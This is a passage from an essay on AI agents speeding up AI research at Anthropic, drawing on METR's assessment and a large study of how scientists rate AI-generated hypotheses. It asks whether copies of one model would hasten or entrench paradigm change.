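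Anthropic's agents also depend heavily on people. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* cites company figures showing that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Agents' working hours passed those of employees in March, but employees still made many of the decisions.

An outside assessment followed in November. Researchers from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Their main estimate was that test scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the tests, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis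 includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. If that were accurate, it would be surprising that overall progress only doubled. The employees may have overestimated the benefit, or they may code faster but spend longer waiting for processors and for colleagues to check their work.

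Other researchers can't easily check METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, in a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said METR had found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

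Even if the 1.9 figure is right, it measures only how fast models improve on existing tests. Agents could double that speed by refining the current paradigm without making a paradigm change any more likely.

### Tests of the agents' research

Agents do best when there is a clear score to improve. In an experiment covered in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, nine Claude agents worked in parallel to close a performance gap on a research problem, sharing their findings on a common forum. They closed 97% of the gap, while two human researchers closed 23%.

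The experiment compared nine agents with two people, so it doesn't show how one agent compares with one person. The result may also be hard to use. Winsome Marketing, apparently describing the same experiment, reports Anthropic's caveat that the findings did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Ideas that work only in small models are a familiar problem in AI research, and agents could produce many of them.

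Choosing what to do next is closer to research taste. Anthropic compared the next steps that people chose in real research sessions with steps that models proposed. According to gentic.news, the best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This suggests that models have improved at choosing how to approach a problem, but not necessarily at choosing the problem. According to the same summary, people are still better at deciding which problems matter and when to give up on an approach.

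Agents have also become good at reproducing published results. In a test called CORE-Bench, a model is given a paper's code and data and has to reproduce its results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Rerunning an analysis is much easier than repeating the study with new data, as the psychologists in the Open Science Collaboration did, but it could help a field catch errors that no one had time to look for.

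### How scientists receive ideas from AI

All of these tests took place in or near AI research, where programs can score many results. In most sciences, people have to decide whether an idea from AI is worth pursuing. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They took 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science and invited the people who wrote them to judge AI-generated ideas about their own research questions.

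For each paper, the researchers used a language model to extract the question and its background, and removed passages that gave away the authors' own hypotheses. They then asked 26 language models to propose hypotheses. Each author received five clearly different hypotheses and rated them from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, how likely they were to be true and how willing the author was to adopt them. The 6,749 scientists who took part resembled non-respondents on every characteristic the researchers could check, though they may have been more curious about AI.

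The scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own. On a similarity scale where 1 means that two texts have the same meaning, an idea that was 0.1 closer to a scientist's own hypothesis scored about 0.3 points higher for probability, 0.2 higher for feasibility and 0.3 lower for novelty. Scientists were also about 0.13 points more willing to adopt it than a less similar idea with the same quality ratings.

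Some of this preference may be reasonable, because the authors had already tested their own hypotheses, which gave them evidence about similar ones that they didn't have about the rest. But that can't easily explain the 0.13 points that remain after the researchers account for how likely the author thought each idea was to be true.

Senior scientists were slightly less willing to adopt the AI ideas, even though they rated the quality no lower than others did. On the nine-point scale, willingness was about 0.16 points lower for the most cited scientist in a field than for the least cited. The difference was largest in the social sciences, where scientists of all ranks also rated the ideas as less novel, less feasible and less likely to be true.

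These results give little reason to think that eminent scientists' dislike of AI ideas will keep those ideas out of their fields. However, the survey measured what people said they would adopt, and saying so didn't commit them to anything. A laboratory head who is only slightly less willing than her students may still decide whether the laboratory works on an idea for a year.

Caution may matter more than seniority in whether scientists adopt a new idea. A one-point increase in how likely an idea seemed to be true raised willingness to adopt it by 0.31 points, compared with 0.12 for a one-point increase in novelty. If agents suggest a hundred ideas and scientists choose among them in this way, they will often reject the more surprising ones.

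### Whether AI tools narrow the range of research

The study also found that models that answer without first reasoning through the problem proposed very similar hypotheses for the same paper. Reasoning models' hypotheses varied more, but the data were insufficient to tell whether they varied as much as people's. Hypotheses from the same company's models were no more alike than those from different companies' models, so a laboratory that uses several companies' models may gain less variety than it expects.

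One weakness of all the models was that they were less likely than people to propose null hypotheses, which say that two things are unrelated or that a treatment has no effect. People seldom propose these either. The models probably suggest so few null hypotheses because publication bias, which Sterling described in 1959, leaves few null results in the published papers they are trained on.

To see whether published research had changed too, Bao and colleagues analysed 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. The share of papers whose abstracts reported no null findings had been falling, but it rose in both fields after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The researchers also mapped the papers by meaning and measured their average distance from the centre. In medicine, papers spread out at first after the release, then moved closer together. Bao and colleagues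 cite an earlier paper in *Nature* by Hao, Xu and colleagues, who also wrote in its title that AI tools "contract science's focus".

The timing suggests, but doesn't show, that AI caused either change. Many papers published in 2023 reported studies that began before ChatGPT existed, so a sudden shift in their abstracts may reflect how people wrote them more than what they studied. If an author asks a language model to make an abstract more appealing, the model may cut the sentence about the null result. In medicine, the end of the rush to study COVID-19 could also have changed the range of topics.

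Bao and colleagues also built a simulation in which AI lets a field run more studies but gives those studies correlated errors. Running more studies averages out independent errors but not shared ones. The best outcome came from a mix of people and AI, with less AI in fields that already had many studies. This result follows largely from the researchers' assumption that greater use of AI makes errors more alike, so the simulation is more useful for explaining the danger than for estimating its size.

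### Why copies could change paradigms faster

When people have to learn a new method, it spreads slowly. Most physicists needed a teacher before they could use Feynman diagrams, and older physicists mostly kept the methods they knew. Agents have no careers to protect and no retirement to wait for. A company could add a new method to every agent's instructions in an afternoon, or train its next model to use it. For this to speed up a change of paradigm, four things need to be true:

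1. Somebody, whether a person or an agent, has the better idea.
2. Agents can use it after reading a description or seeing examples.
3. A reasonably cheap trial shows that it is better.
4. The people in charge let the agents switch and provide the computing power.

The second premise has the most support. The nine agents passed findings to each other through a forum, and models can already rerun published studies. The third is doubtful for an idea that helps only in very large models. The fourth still depends on a few executives, no matter how many agents would use the idea.

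A bad idea that looks good could also reach every copy as quickly as a good one. Louis and Dubova's artificial scientists similarly copied theories that only appeared to succeed.

### Why copies could entrench the current paradigm

Copies could instead make it harder to leave the current paradigm. This expectation has premises of its own:

1. Copies make similar judgements, so few of them pursue an idea that the rest reject.
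2. Those judgements favour whatever was common in the papers the model learned from.
3. People accept the agents' choices, or are too busy to correct them.

The first premise fits the older kind of language model better than the reasoning models that now do research. The missing null hypotheses support the second premise. Bao and colleagues also trained a small model on the scientists' ratings. The biology version correctly predicted 69% of the time which of two ideas a scientist would find more novel. Human reviewers of conference papers agreed 61% of the time about which of two papers was better. A company could use such a model to choose among its agents' ideas, but every choice would reflect the taste of the scientists surveyed. Bao and colleagues warn that it is harder to reproduce how a field's taste changes.

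The third premise doesn't hold yet because people still intervene often, but this could change as their attention becomes scarcer. At Anthropic, the share of interactive AI sessions used to set up, direct and supervise agents rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to Business Today.

People may also come to share the agents' habits. At OpenAI, researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help. Attendance has fallen at several teams' office hours for help with experiments, and one team has stopped holding them to work on other improvements. Colleagues, whose advice varied, are giving less of it, while agents that run on the same model give everyone similar advice. In physics, beginners took up Feynman diagrams, but Anthropic is hiring fewer beginners, with the junior share of its technical hiring down from 27% to 9%.

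A field made up of copies of one model might lack researchers who persist with unpopular ideas, as Hinton, LeCun and Bengio did with neural networks while leading conferences rejected their papers. A model trained on the papers those conferences accepted might have advised every researcher to use support vector machines. But a company could create dissent on purpose by instructing 300 of its 30,000 agents to work on unpopular methods for a year. None of the agents would risk losing a job, though someone would still have to choose the methods and take processors away from other work.

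Both expectations can be right, each about a different stage of the same change. Once a new method has clearly proved better, copies of an AI agent might adopt it in weeks, whereas image-recognition researchers took about two years. But the copies might still take longer than people to put in the years of unrewarded work a method needs before it can prove better.

### How to tell which is happening

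An experiment could separate these stages. Researchers would write a set of small machine learning problems in which an unusual method works better than the standard one, and a matching set in which it works worse. They would run many agents on each problem without mentioning the unusual method, then post a trial result in its favour where all the agents could read it. In the matching set, this result would be a fluke that disappears when an agent repeats the trial.

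| What to record | If copies speed up change | If copies entrench what is common |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that try the unusual method before the result appears | Many | Almost none |
| Agents that switch when the result is sound | Nearly all, quickly | Few, or only after many more results |
| Agents that keep the method when the result is a fluke | Few, because they repeat the trial | Few, because they never switched |

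If hardly any copies of an agent try an unusual method at first, but nearly all switch to it once they see a sound result, then copies spread new ideas well but rarely start them. If most of them also keep the method after seeing a result that was only a fluke, they are following each other more than the evidence. Human teams should work on the same problems for comparison, since people might ignore the unusual method just as often.

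Companies could look for the same pattern in their own records by picking methods published after a model's training data ended, some similar to current practice and some not, and counting how many agents used each kind without being told to. Anthropic and OpenAI already sort their agents' work into detailed categories, so they may only need to add one for where each method came from.
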